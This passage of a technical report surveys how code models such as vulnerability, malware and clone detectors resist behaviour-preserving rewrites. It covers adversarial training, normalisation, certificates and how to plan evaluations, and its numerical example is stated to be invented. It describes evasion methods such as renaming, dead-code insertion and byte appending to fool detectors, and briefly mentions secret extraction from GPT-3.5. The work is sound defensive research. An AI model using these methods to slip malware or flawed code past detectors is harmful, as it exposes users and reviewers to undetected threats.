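Augmentation helped only the token network, while searching also helped the network that takes paths through the syntax tree. Part of the token network's improvement under attack came from better performance on all code, since its clean F1 also rose by almost 6 points. The last column removes that part, and each step of the search still reduces the drop under attack.

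The same eight rules appear in training and testing, so the table shows only that searching makes training on *known* rules work better.

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an older malware study, has a similar limit. It represents each program as a list of features, each present or absent, and trains detectors against four search methods that can add features but not remove them. The detector trained with a randomised search also resisted an attack that none of the detectors had been trained against. The attack's search method was new to the detector, but it too could only add features from the same list.

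Lucas and colleagues provide stronger evidence that searching helps with new attacks. They changed the bytes that most influenced MalConv's output, without trying to keep the program runnable. These examples follow none of the three attacks' rules, but training on them still lowered the success rate of displacement from 90% to 67%, of in-place changes from 26% to 22%, and of appending from 84% to 54%. So a model can gain some robustness by learning to depend less on a few bytes, whatever rule an attacker uses to change them. However, the model also caught considerably less unmodified malware, 86% instead of 96% at the same false-alarm rate.

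### Stronger training rewrites

Two implementations of the same transformation can differ in how much they affect a model. Hooda and colleagues used this in Auto-SPT, where a language model designs and implements the transformations. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives five Python programs and the transformations proposed so far, and must propose a different one. It then writes 20 candidate implementations of each transformation. Auto-SPT tries each candidate on 1,000 sample programs and keeps the one with the highest average reward. The reward is zero if the rewritten program fails its unit tests. Otherwise it is the program's distance $L$ from the original, which is one minus a clone detector's estimated probability that the two programs do the same thing.

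Auto-SPT combines rules with a ten-round beam search. After each round, it keeps the five programs that pass the tests and are most distant from the original.

Hooda and colleagues compared hand-written and generated versions of their four rules for names, conditions, loops and `if` branches. The generated versions were clearly stronger against a fine-tuned CodeBERT clone detector, where they raised the search's mean distance from 0.243 to 0.514. On three other detectors, they raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

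Hooda and colleagues used CodeBERT in the training experiment too. They fine-tuned it on programs of which half, on average, had been changed by one randomly chosen rule, in either its hand-written or its generated version. Training on the hand-written versions helped mainly against those same versions. Training on the generated versions helped against both, but only slightly against 20 new rules that Gemini had designed. They plot these results without giving the numbers, so readers can't calculate how much of the benefit carried over.

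This comparison nearly isolates the effect of strength, since the four types of rule, the detector and the training procedure are the same. The versions still differ in how many programs they can change and in the style of the code they produce. Even so, the result suggests strength helps mostly within a type of rule. Gemini wrote both the generated training rules and the 20 new ones. Any shared style should have made transfer easier, but the benefit was still slight.

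The malware results suggest that strength and resemblance work together. Lucas and colleagues varied how many rounds of search they used to make each training example:

| Training attack and rounds | Displacement | In-place | Appending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement, 1 round | 30% | 19% | 79% |
| Displacement, 10 rounds | 10% | 13% | 55% |
| In-place, 1 round | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| In-place, 10 rounds | 82% | 7% | 89% |

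The last three columns give the success rate of each attack. Ten rounds of displacement made the model much more robust to appending, perhaps because the later rounds made the added bytes more misleading. Ten rounds of in-place changes made it more robust to in-place changes but, if anything, less robust to appending. A longer search evidently helps against another attack only if it produces something that attack also uses.

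The attacks used in training can also be too strong. When Lucas and colleagues trained a model with appended bytes worth up to 5% of a file's size, it caught only 17% of unmodified malware at the usual false-alarm rate, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. Training with a 1% limit avoided this problem and gave some protection against attacks that added up to 5%.

### More kinds of rewrite

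A model trained on many kinds of rewrite should presumably cope better with a new one. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls for diverse and provably correct transformations, and warns that without them adversarial training may fail against new strategies or damage performance on ordinary code.

Counting rules is a poor measure of diversity, since twenty ways of renaming a variable are still all renaming. Hooda and colleagues instead measure how far apart a set of rules can drive two versions of the same program. The $k$-step diameter of a set $T$ is

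$$\mathcal{D}_k^T(x) = \max_{p,\,p'} L(p, p'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ range over all programs that $k$ rules from $T$ can produce from $x$. The diversity of the set is its diameter divided by the average diameter after removing one rule:

$$\Delta_k^T(x) = \frac{\mathcal{D}_k^T(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\,\mathcal{D}_k^{T \setminus \{t\}}(x)}.$$

If the full set has a diameter of 0.9 and removing a rule reduces it to 0.6 on average, the diversity is 1.5. A value of 1 means no single rule adds anything to the diameter. The measure depends on the detector as well as the rules, because the distances come from the detector.

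Hooda and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how strong a sequence of $k$ rules can be, as a product of $k$ diversity values. The limit is very uninformative because every set of rules satisfies it, diverse or not. Removing a rule can't increase a maximum, so each diversity value is at least 1, and so is their product, while the distance between two programs can never exceed 1.

The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. They compare five generated versions of each of the four old rules, 20 in total, with 20 new rules. Against CodeBERT, the search reached a mean distance of 0.533 with the old types of rule and 0.947 with the new ones. For GraphCodeBERT, the distances were 0.147 and 0.721. Since both sets contain the same number of implementations, the difference must come from what the rules do. New types of rule make a better attack, but the experiments did not test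 whether they also make better training data, because the models were trained only on the four old types.

Lucas and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of all three malware attacks, with the same total number of examples as the models trained on a single attack. It was about as robust to each attack as the model trained on that attack alone, and more robust to appending, which succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 30% against the model trained only on appending. Because the mixed model had been trained on all three attacks, they also tested it on an outside collection of seven transformations, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It caught 49% of the rewritten malware, compared with 23% for the original model.

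This is the best evidence here that adversarial training can help with rewrites from outside the training set, but it has two weaknesses. Some of the seven transformations add material to the file, as appending does, so they were not entirely new. Lucas and colleagues also didn't test the collection on models trained on a single attack. One of those models might have done just as well, which would mean that the variety of attacks in training didn't help.

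Zhu and colleagues doubt that more data will help, and they conclude that approaches such as pre-training with data augmentation are not effective. They argue that code models must already have seen many natural rewrites during pre-training, since the rewrites in their study came from ordinary repositories, yet the newest agents still fail on them. Their conclusion goes further than their results. A model that trains on both versions of a function learns what refactored code looks like, but that data doesn't show whether a vulnerability in the first version is still present in the second. Fine-tuning on labelled pairs would supply that information, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test it.

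A direct test of variety would keep the number of rewritten training programs fixed, draw them from one, three or nine transformation families, and attack each model with a family outside all of them. None of these studies ran such a test. Risse and Böhme's mixture of nine rules came closest, but it included near-duplicates of some of the held-out rules.

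## Normalisation and certificates, and the transformations they cover

Training on rewritten programs shows a model only a sample of each kind of rewrite, with no guarantee that it will handle the others. Normalisation and certificates instead cover every rewrite in a stated set. Normalisation removes the differences between rewrites before the classifier runs, while a certificate proves a limit on how much those differences can affect its output. Both methods need the set to be defined in advance, so here a transformation counts as known if it is in the set and unknown otherwise.

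### A standard form for names

Normalisation converts every program to a standard form, in training and in use, and the classifier receives only that form. A simple normaliser for names calls the variables and parameters `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of first appearance. It turns `first_byte` into this:

```c
int first_byte(const char *v1, size_t v2) {
    char v3[16] = {0};
    memcpy(v3, v1, v2);
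    return v3[0];
}
```

The renamed version from the start of the report, with `a`, `b` and `c`, gives exactly the same text. If $N(x)$ is the standard form of $x$ and $x'$ is any renaming of $x$, then $N(x') = N(x)$, so

$$f(N(x')) = f(N(x)).$$

This holds for any classifier $f$ and any attacker. A search over 15,000 candidate names, with full access to the model's parameters, achieves nothing.

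The dead branch gets through, however:

```c
int first_byte(const char *v1, size_t v2) {
    char v3[16] = {0};
    if (sizeof v3 < 16) return -1;
    memcpy(v3, v1, v2);
    return v3[0];
}
```

The classifier now receives different text, and its answer may change. Insertion also gives an attacker some control over names again, because declaring an unused variable above `buf` changes `buf` to `v4`. Swapping the parameters also changes the numbering.

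Some detectors normalise as a side effect of how they prepare their input. Lekssays and colleagues extract slices of code that never include comments, so deleting comments has no effect on their detector. Its robustness to the other rewrites they tested varied between datasets.

A network's design can provide the same kind of guarantee. In *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) built a transformer called SymC that uses the dependencies between statements instead of their positions in the text. Swapping `x=2` and `y=4` doesn't change the dependencies, so it can't change the prediction. In a test, such reorderings changed none of SymC's predicted function names, but changed 18% of CodeLlama's and 61% of code2vec's. Pei and colleagues separately tested SymC on other kinds of rewrite, for which it had no guarantee, and it did better than earlier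 models.

### Any sequence of listed rules

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (2022), extend normalisation from names to any list of rules. They write the list as a relation $R$, a set of pairs $(x, z)$ in which one rule turns $x$ into $z$. A relational adversary may apply as many rules as it likes, in any order, so from $x$ it can reach

$$T(x) = \{z : x \to_R^* z\},$$

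where the star stands for any number of steps, including none. A classifier resists this adversary on every program exactly when $f(x) = f(z)$ for every pair in $R$, since equal labels at each step mean equal labels along the whole chain.

Wang and colleagues' normaliser puts two programs in the same group if the rules can turn each into the other, and replaces every program with one fixed member of its group. They prove that this doesn't lower the best achievable worst-case accuracy over all reachable rewrites. Without normalisation, a classifier that gave two members of a group different labels wouldn't be robust on either, because an attacker could rewrite one into the other. Accuracy on unmodified code can still fall, because programs in the same group may have different correct labels.

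Normalisation works less well for one-way rules. Suppose an attacker can add code to a bare template $x$ to make either $z_1$ or $z_2$, which have different labels, but can't remove code. If the template makes up 2% of programs and the other two 49% each, normalisation gives all three the same label and gets only about half of them right. Labelling $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately gives a worst-case accuracy of 98%. Wang and colleagues therefore normalise the two-way rules and use adversarial training for one-way rules such as adding code.

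Finding the exact standard form can take far too long, because a program with just ten calls, each with three interchangeable versions, already has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ variants. An earlier version of the study, *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), describes a shortcut that counts features such as `for` loops and unused variables, then applies rules that lower the total until none can lower it further. The process must end because each step lowers the total by at least one, but it may stop at different forms for two programs that should share one.

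### The cost of a standard form in authorship

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on C++ programs by 204 contestants. The attack searches over sequences of transformations drawn from 42 options, and the normaliser covers 35 of those options. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network trained in three different ways.

| Test programs | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Normalisation |
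| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| 35 covered options, search ignores the normaliser | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| 35 covered options, search uses the normaliser | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| All 42 options, search uses the normaliser | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

Accuracy fell by up to 7.5 points under rewrites that the normaliser was supposed to cover. With an exact normaliser, the first three scores in the last column would have been equal. The proof applies only to an exact normaliser, so testing is needed to measure how close the implemented one comes.

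Adding the seven uncovered options lowered accuracy by another 21 points. An evaluator could easily have missed this drop. In the 2020 version, an attack that used all 42 options but ignored the normaliser when choosing among them left accuracy at 71.5%, because the normaliser undid most of its changes. An attacker who knows about the normaliser concentrates on the changes it doesn't undo.

Normalisation also lowered performance on unmodified programs by almost 10 points. A preference for `for` over `while`, or for `printf` over `cout`, is evidence of who wrote a program, and the standard form removes it. Wang and colleagues did not normalise names because that would remove too much of this evidence, so an attacker can still change them. They also left out inlining functions because other files might still call them.

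The comparison with adversarial training is less conclusive than it looks, because searching for rewrites was so slow that Wang and colleagues had to train against a weakened attack. Even that training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours.

### Interchangeable calls in malware

In malware detection, converting programs to a standard form reduced accuracy much less. Wang and colleagues used data from Al-Dujaili and colleagues that records which of 22,761 system and library calls each Windows program uses. Their attacker can add calls or replace a call with an equivalent one. The normaliser merges each of nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent calls into one feature, which records whether a program uses any call in the group.

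| Training | Malware missed, unmodified | Malware missed, under attack | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, on additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial, on both kinds of change | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalised replacements, adversarial training on additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

Replacing calls was an unknown transformation for the detector trained only on additions, which missed nine in ten malicious programs. The 5.5% in the last row is a result on known transformations, because the attacker's replacements came from the same groups that the normaliser merges. The normaliser wouldn't merge a pair of equivalent calls missing from its list, and the experiment didn't include any such pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown set of rewrites.

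### Using less of the program and declining to answer

A model can also learn which parts of a program to ignore. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. They represent a program as a graph and remove as many edges as they can without making the model's predictions noticeably worse, a step they call representation refinement. For example, the function's name and number of arguments are enough to predict the type that `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns. Once the unneeded edges are removed, renaming `hex` cannot change the prediction.

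They combine this with adversarial training and with abstention, where the model makes no prediction if its confidence is below a threshold. They apply several models in sequence, each using the types that earlier models predicted.

Abstention changes what a robustness score means. Bielik and Vechev count a prediction as robust if every rewrite they try leads to either the right answer or no answer, so a model that never answered would score 100%. One of their networks scored 99.98% while declining to answer about 70% of the time. Their breakdown gives a fuller picture of that network:

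| Result over all rewrites tried | Ordinary training | Full method, always answers | Full method, may decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 47.4% | 62.3% | 26.4% |
| Wrong at least once | 52.6% | 37.7% | 0.02% |
| Never wrong, but declines at least once | – | – | 73.6% |

The abstaining model has the lowest worst-case accuracy of the three, a measure that gives no credit for declining to answer. It also has by far the smallest share of predictions that an attacker can make wrong. Which measure matters more depends on what happens to the unanswered cases. A code editor can simply leave a type blank, but if a malware scanner lets a file run whenever it has no answer, an attacker gains as much from making it abstain as from making it misclassify the file.

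These scores come from a search of up to 1,300 attempts per prediction, so they do not prove robustness. Training and testing also used the same kinds of rewrites. Bielik and Vechev traced the few remaining errors to code structures that appeared in neither the training programs nor the rewrites.

### A certificate from a vote

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular prediction. Randomised smoothing can provide one by replacing a single prediction with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, apply this to code without retraining the classifier. They make 100 copies of a program, choose 90% of the identifiers at random in each copy, and insert, replace or delete characters in them. For example, `env` might become `enQv` wherever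 it appears. The most common label among the copies becomes the prediction.

The *certified radius* is the number of identifiers that an attacker can rename, in any way, without changing the winner. To see where it comes from, suppose that each copy hides all but $k$ of the program's $h$ identifiers behind a mask. If the attacker renames $r$ of them, some copies still hide every renamed identifier, and those copies are the same as before the attack. The share of copies that the attacker can influence is

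$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

If the correct label is sure to get at least a share $p$ of the votes on the original program, and $p - \beta > \tfrac{1}{2}$, it still wins after the attack.

Suppose each copy of `first_byte` leaves one of the three identifiers `src`, `n` and `buf` visible. If all 100 copies get the label "vulnerable", then $p$ is at least 0.93 with 99.9% confidence. Renaming one identifier gives $\beta = 1/3$, and $0.93 - 0.33 = 0.60$, so the label is safe. Renaming two leaves only 0.27, so the certified radius is 1.

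The 99.9% refers to the random drawing of the copies, not to the share of attacks covered. Among 1,000 such certificates, one might be wrong because of an unlucky draw.

Han and colleagues report these average radii for CodeBERT:

| Task | Identifiers per sample | Certified radius | Average share certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect detection | 6.55 | 1.63 | 29% |
| Clone detection | 8.20 | 2.39 | 31% |

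Accuracy on defects stayed at about 62%. The vote also reduced the success rate of ALERT, the attack that picks natural names, from 46.8% to 8.7%. The vote takes about 0.7 seconds per function, compared with about 0.01 seconds for retraining-based defences.

The proof has two problems. The more serious is that it assumes masked identifiers, whereas Han and colleagues only edited characters in their experiments. A few edits to a long misleading name can leave much of it readable, so a copy of the attacked program needn't match any copy of the original. The reported radii are therefore not strictly proved for the method they ran. Replacing the chosen identifiers with a fixed mask would fix this, but it might change the accuracy. The other problem is that they subtract $\beta$ multiplied by an upper estimate of the vote share, instead of $\beta$ itself. This treats the vote as independent of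 whether a renamed identifier is visible, which it may not be. The error is negligible when nearly all the copies agree.

Even a sound certificate of this size would cover only modest renaming. Renaming one variable usually stays within the radius, but shortening every name does not. The radius counts only identifiers, so the certificate would not cover added dead code, reordered parameters, new helper functions or changed loops. Han and colleagues also tested CODA, an attack that changes a program's structure, and its success rate on defects fell from 44.4% to 11.7%. This is useful evidence of robustness beyond renaming, but not a proven guarantee.

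Hiding every identifier would make $\beta$ zero and extend the certificate to all renaming. This would have the same effect as normalising names, so the classifier would lose any information the names contain.

### Does a guarantee make tests on unknown transformations unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on guarantees starts from the fact that failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe a cycle in which defenders fix one weakness and attackers find another. A certificate ends this cycle within its limits, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues write mainly about small changes to images, and regard resistance to those as a minimum requirement for use where security matters.

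This argument holds for new search methods. If a normaliser handles names exactly, there is no reason to test the classifier against a new renaming attack, because such an attack still only changes names. But the guarantee does not cover transformations outside the list, such as inserting a single dead branch.

A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted label can't change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that it doesn't show the label is correct. Han and colleagues count a radius only when the vote matches the true label, which a user doesn't know. A classifier with 62% accuracy would therefore also give users certificates for some wrong answers. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can still improve security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other defences.

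A longer list can't solve the problem completely. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide a property of programs' behaviour unless every program has the property or none does. A classifier is an algorithm that always finishes with an answer. If it accepted any program and always gave equivalent programs the same label, it would be deciding a property of their behaviour, so it would have to give every program the same label. A classifier that accepts any program and uses more than one label must therefore change its answer under some rewrite that preserves behaviour. The theorem doesn't identify that rewrite, which may be one that no programmer or attacker would use, so finding the rewrites that matter still requires testing with ones outside the list.

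## How to plan and report an evaluation

Most of the mistakes that spoil a test on unknown transformations happen before anyone trains a model. If one version of a program is in the training set and another is in the test set, or if the researcher picks the held-out transformations after seeing results, no later analysis can correct the problem. The steps below are therefore listed in the order an evaluator should take them.

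### State who may rewrite the code

An evaluation should start from a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. For a vulnerability detector, it could read like this:

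> A contributor to an open-source project wants the detector to label a function "safe" even though it contains a memory error. The contributor has a copy of the detector and plenty of time. The rewritten function must keep the error, pass the project's tests and look ordinary to a reviewer.

This rules out odd names and obvious junk code, and calls for a worst-case score. When only a company's own developers rewrite the code, an average score over common changes is better.

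The intended use also determines which programs to test on. A company that will keep using the detector on the projects in its training data should hold back the newest code from those projects for testing. A vendor that sells the detector to other companies should hold back whole projects.

### Divide the programs before rewriting them

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, warns against augmenting a dataset before splitting it. Suppose an evaluator makes four rewrites of every function and then assigns each of the five versions at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. For any version in the test set, the probability that the other four are also there is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Nearly every test function would therefore have a variant in the training set, so a detector could do well on a held-out transformation by recognising the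 function and repeating its training label.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured in *Chasing Shadows* how much leaked test data can inflate a score. They fine-tuned the code model CodeT5+ on three vulnerability datasets, with and without part of the test set added to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Rewritten copies of test programs would probably inflate the score less than exact copies, but even half that increase could hide a sizeable loss of robustness.

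The minimum is to keep each function and its variants in the same split. *Identifying Obfuscated Code through Graph-Based Semantic Analysis of Binary Code* (2025) does this for one dataset and uses a stricter split, by project, for another. All functions from zlib, lz4 and minilua go to training and validation, and those from sqlite and freetype go to testing, so a model can't benefit from coding habits peculiar to one project. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for binary similarity, also splits most of its data by project.

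Even separate projects share code. *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* (2024) describes a dataset of programs compiled from GitHub repositories, with all programs from the same source code kept on the same side of the split. One function still appeared in more than 783,000 of the programs, so an evaluator has to remove duplicates as well as split by source.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes a further problem with vulnerability datasets. One commit may fix the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. It can also put a patched function in the training set and its vulnerable version in the test set. Splitting by project avoids both problems. An evaluator who splits by date should at least keep all the code from a commit in the same set.

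### Hold out whole families

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* provides a grouping of transformations that an evaluation can reuse. It sorts 51 rules into 17 families by what they change (such as constants, declarations or loops) and how they change it (reordering existing parts, adding or removing redundant parts, or replacing one form with another).

Those families are too narrow for a held-out test. An unused declaration, an unused computation and a branch that never runs belong to three different families, but all three are dead code, so it is better to hold out all the redundant edits together. Many of the rules also come in opposite pairs, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop and the reverse, and both directions belong on the same side of the split.

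A held-out family of rewrites also has to be able to lower the model's score. In 27 of 29 tests of clone detectors, applying all the reordering rules together changed F1 by less than one point. An evaluator who held out only those rules would find almost no gap, whether or not training had made the model more robust. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, warns more generally that evaluations cover less because they rely mostly on lightweight rewrites.

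It helps to include several versions of each change. On one dataset, converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's F1 by 0.90 points, and converting them to `do-while` loops lowered it by 1.06. The losses are nearly equal, but only 38% of the program pairs that CodeBERT newly misclassified after either conversion were newly misclassified after both.

The evaluator should choose the held-out transformation families from the threat model or from published results, and record the choice with a date before training starts. Someone who chooses after seeing the trained model's scores may unintentionally keep the families on which the model scored well.

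### Tune without the held-out families

The evaluator should use only validation programs, either unmodified or rewritten with known transformations, to make training decisions such as when to stop, what share of the programs to rewrite and where to set the threshold. Risse and Böhme broke this rule by reporting each model's results from the epoch that scored best on the test set.

Leave-one-out designs can leak in a less obvious way, through tuning. If one model is tuned on all the families and its settings are reused for the models that each have one family held out, every held-out family has influenced those settings. Tuning each model separately, on only its own training families, avoids this. Using the settings from ordinary training without further tuning also avoids it and takes less compute.

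If a poor score on dead code leads the researcher to change the training method, dead code has become part of the tuning. The revised model then needs testing on a new held-out family of transformations.

### Attack the finished model

The attacker in the test should know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where designers assume everyone knows the algorithm and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. A detector that votes over randomly altered copies of a program may keep its fresh random draws secret, but the evaluator should assume attackers know its normalisation rules.

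There are two reasons to design attacks for the particular defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so those attacks may fail against a new defence for accidental reasons. Some defences also disrupt the search for inputs that fool the model without removing those inputs. In gradient masking, for example, the defence makes the gradient useless as a guide for the search. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and warn against testing only with the attacks used in training.

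For code classifiers, the right adaptation depends on the defence:

- After adversarial training, the evaluator should run the search again on the new model instead of reusing old examples.
- If the detector normalises its input, the search should score each candidate after normalisation and so concentrate on changes that survive it.
- If the detector votes over random copies, the search should average each candidate's score over many draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest first checking that the attack works when the randomness is fixed.

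Fixed attacks still produce misleading results. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that reconstruct training data from a model. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings, although the defences changed the gradients the attacks relied on. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more private data.

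A failed attack needs checking too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high accuracy under attack can mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, gives no way to tell which. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that also work for code. The attack should succeed on a similar model without the defence, a search that uses the gradient should beat random choices, and doubling the length of the search should make little difference to the success rate. If the rate rises noticeably, the original search was too short.

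Scionis and colleagues also show how to divide a limited number of queries among several attacks. They keep the best result for each image and give each attack more queries only where the extra queries help most. Some attacks got 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries. In a test on code, a search over variable names might likewise stop improving early, and the remaining queries would be more useful in a search over inserted code.

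### Four families and six models

Suppose an evaluator has four families of transformations and 2,000 test functions from projects outside the training data. One model has ordinary training and a clean accuracy of 80%. A second is trained on all four families and has a clean accuracy of 79.5%. Four more models are each trained on three families, with a different family held out each time. These numbers are invented.

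| Family | Functions changed | Ordinary training | Known (trained on all four) | Unknown (this family held out) | Gap, with 95% interval | Clean accuracy, family held out | Worst case, family held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | 99% | 74 | 79 | 76 | 3 (1 to 5) | 79.7 | 58 |
| Dead code | 100% | 66 | 78 | 68 | 10 (8 to 12) | 79.4 | 39 |
| Reordering | 62% | 72 | 78 | 71 | 7 (4 to 10) | 79.1 | 57 |
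| Control flow | 73% | 70 | 77 | 72 | 5 (2 to 8) | 79.6 | 54 |
| **Mean** | | **70.5** | **78** | **71.75** | **6.25 (4.5 to 8)** | **79.45** | **52** |

The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points, except in the first column of numbers. Each row covers only the functions that its transformation family changed. For simplicity, the ordinary model's clean accuracy is 80% in every row. The intervals allow for differences between projects and between three training runs. The worst case comes from a search of up to 500 queries per function within the held-out family.

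Rewriting costs the ordinary model $80 - 70.5 = 9.5$ points on average. Training on all four families recovers most of this loss, and training on the other three recovers little:

$$\frac{78 - 70.5}{9.5} \approx 79\%, \qquad \frac{71.75 - 70.5}{9.5} \approx 13\%.$$

The known-unknown gap is $78 - 71.75 = 6.25$ points.

Reordering is the only family on which training on the other families lowered accuracy, from 72% to 71%. The difference is about 12 of the 1,240 functions that reordering changed, and could be due to chance. The model trained on the other families also has a clean accuracy 0.9 points below the ordinary model's. Reordering lowers its accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 8 for the ordinary model, so it is slightly less accurate in general but hardly less robust to reordering.

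Pooling all the tests into one average would hide the gap. Each of the last four models has three known families and one unknown. If these models score 78% on average on their known families, like the model trained on all four, the pooled accuracy is

$$\frac{3 \times 78 + 71.75}{4} \approx 76.4\%.$$

This average looks like a recovery of about 62% of the loss, but the recovery on unknown families is only 13%. Adding more known families to the test would raise the average further without changing how the models handle an unknown one. With nine known families and one unknown, the average would be 77.4%.

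Pooling individual rewrites would also give the most weight to the families with the most variants, so the table averages within each family first.

Each column of the table supports a different claim:

| Column | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Functions changed | How much of the code the result applies to |
| Ordinary training | How much this kind of rewrite hurts a detector with no special training |
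| Known | How well training works against kinds of rewrite that the designers thought of |
| Unknown | How well the detector copes with a kind they left out |
| Gap | How far the known score overstates performance on the held-out kind |
| Clean accuracy | Whether a change under rewriting is only a change in general accuracy |
| Worst case | An upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who uses this kind of rewrite |

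The last column matters most for a detector that has to resist attack. The detector's mean score on unknown rewrites is 71.75%, but a patient attacker who inserts dead code leaves it right on at most 39% of functions.

### Details to report with the table

Readers also need to know exactly which model the evaluator tested, because versions with the same name can behave very differently. Evertz and colleagues found that attacks extracted a secret from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.6% of the time and from another 16.1% of the time. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 gave too little detail to identify the model.

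The report should state the input limit and how many functions exceed it. About 42% of the vulnerable functions in Devign are longer than 512 tokens, and rewriting can push more over the limit. In the clone detection study, functions that crossed the estimated limit were misclassified more often than others that grew by a similar proportion.

Batch size, the number of programs a model processes at once, can affect measured robustness. The clone detector ASTNN pads shorter programs to match the longest in the batch, and its F1 on one set of unmodified code fell from 95.9 to 88.8 when it processed pairs one at a time. The rewrites then seemed to do almost no harm, because the score on the original code had dropped nearly to the score on the rewritten code.

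Publishing the result for every function and every version lets others recompute the scores and look for faulty rewrites. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and trained models so that others can try their own attacks.

### What to keep on a small budget

The number of models depends on the design:

| Design | Models for 4 families | Models for 17 families |
| --- | --- | --- |
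| Ordinary training, and one model with a family held out | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary training, and one model per family trained on that family alone | 5 | 18 |
| Ordinary training, training on all, and each family held out in turn | 6 | 19 |
| The same, and every pair of families held out | 12 | 155 |

Holding out pairs of transformation families can show whether a model handled one held-out family because it had trained on a similar one, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of families. Training each model three times also triples the number of runs.

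Risse and Böhme needed 60 GPU-days, which, judging by their design, covered about 210 trained models, or roughly seven hours per model. At that rate, three runs of each of the six models in the example would take about five days on one GPU, and the largest design in the table would take more than four months.

An evaluator with only two days should run the first design three times and hold out the family the likely attacker would use. In the example, with dead code held out, training on the other families recovers 2 of the 14 points lost. Without the model trained on everything, the evaluator couldn't calculate the gap, but would know whether the training helps against the rewrite that matters most.

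Worst-case searches can use a random sample of functions. With 200 functions, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 39% from 68%. Splitting by project and recording the held-out family in advance take almost no computing time, so even an evaluation with a small compute budget can do both.

### When a held-out set stops being unknown

Transformations in a public held-out set are no longer unknown to models that others train on them. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes a vulnerability detector whose training includes random renaming and equivalent expressions, such as `i = i + 1` for `i++`. Renaming is therefore a known transformation for this detector, even if a benchmark lists it as "unknown". Because the label depends on both the model and the test, evaluators have to check it again for each new evaluation.

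Repeated use can spoil a test set even if nobody trains on it. Suppose 20 teams submit equally good detectors and each score has a standard error of 0.9 points. The best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, through luck. If the teams then build on the top-scoring detector, they are tuning to the test set.

A model's pre-training data may also include a published test set. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, recommends keeping the test data hidden behind a public leaderboard, and notes that some benchmarks include canary strings, distinctive text that helps detect leaked test data. Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on programs written after the model's training data was collected. Even with new programs, the model may have seen the transformations during training.

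The drawback of hidden transformations is that outsiders can't check whether the rewrites are correct, and published rules have often turned out to be faulty. One compromise is to use a hidden set for a year, then publish it and replace it with new families of transformations. Others could then check the old results, and any later scores on the retired set would count as results on known transformations. An evaluation can keep its test set hidden and still assume that the attacker knows the defence, because the purpose of hiding the set is to keep the detector's designers from seeing it in advance.
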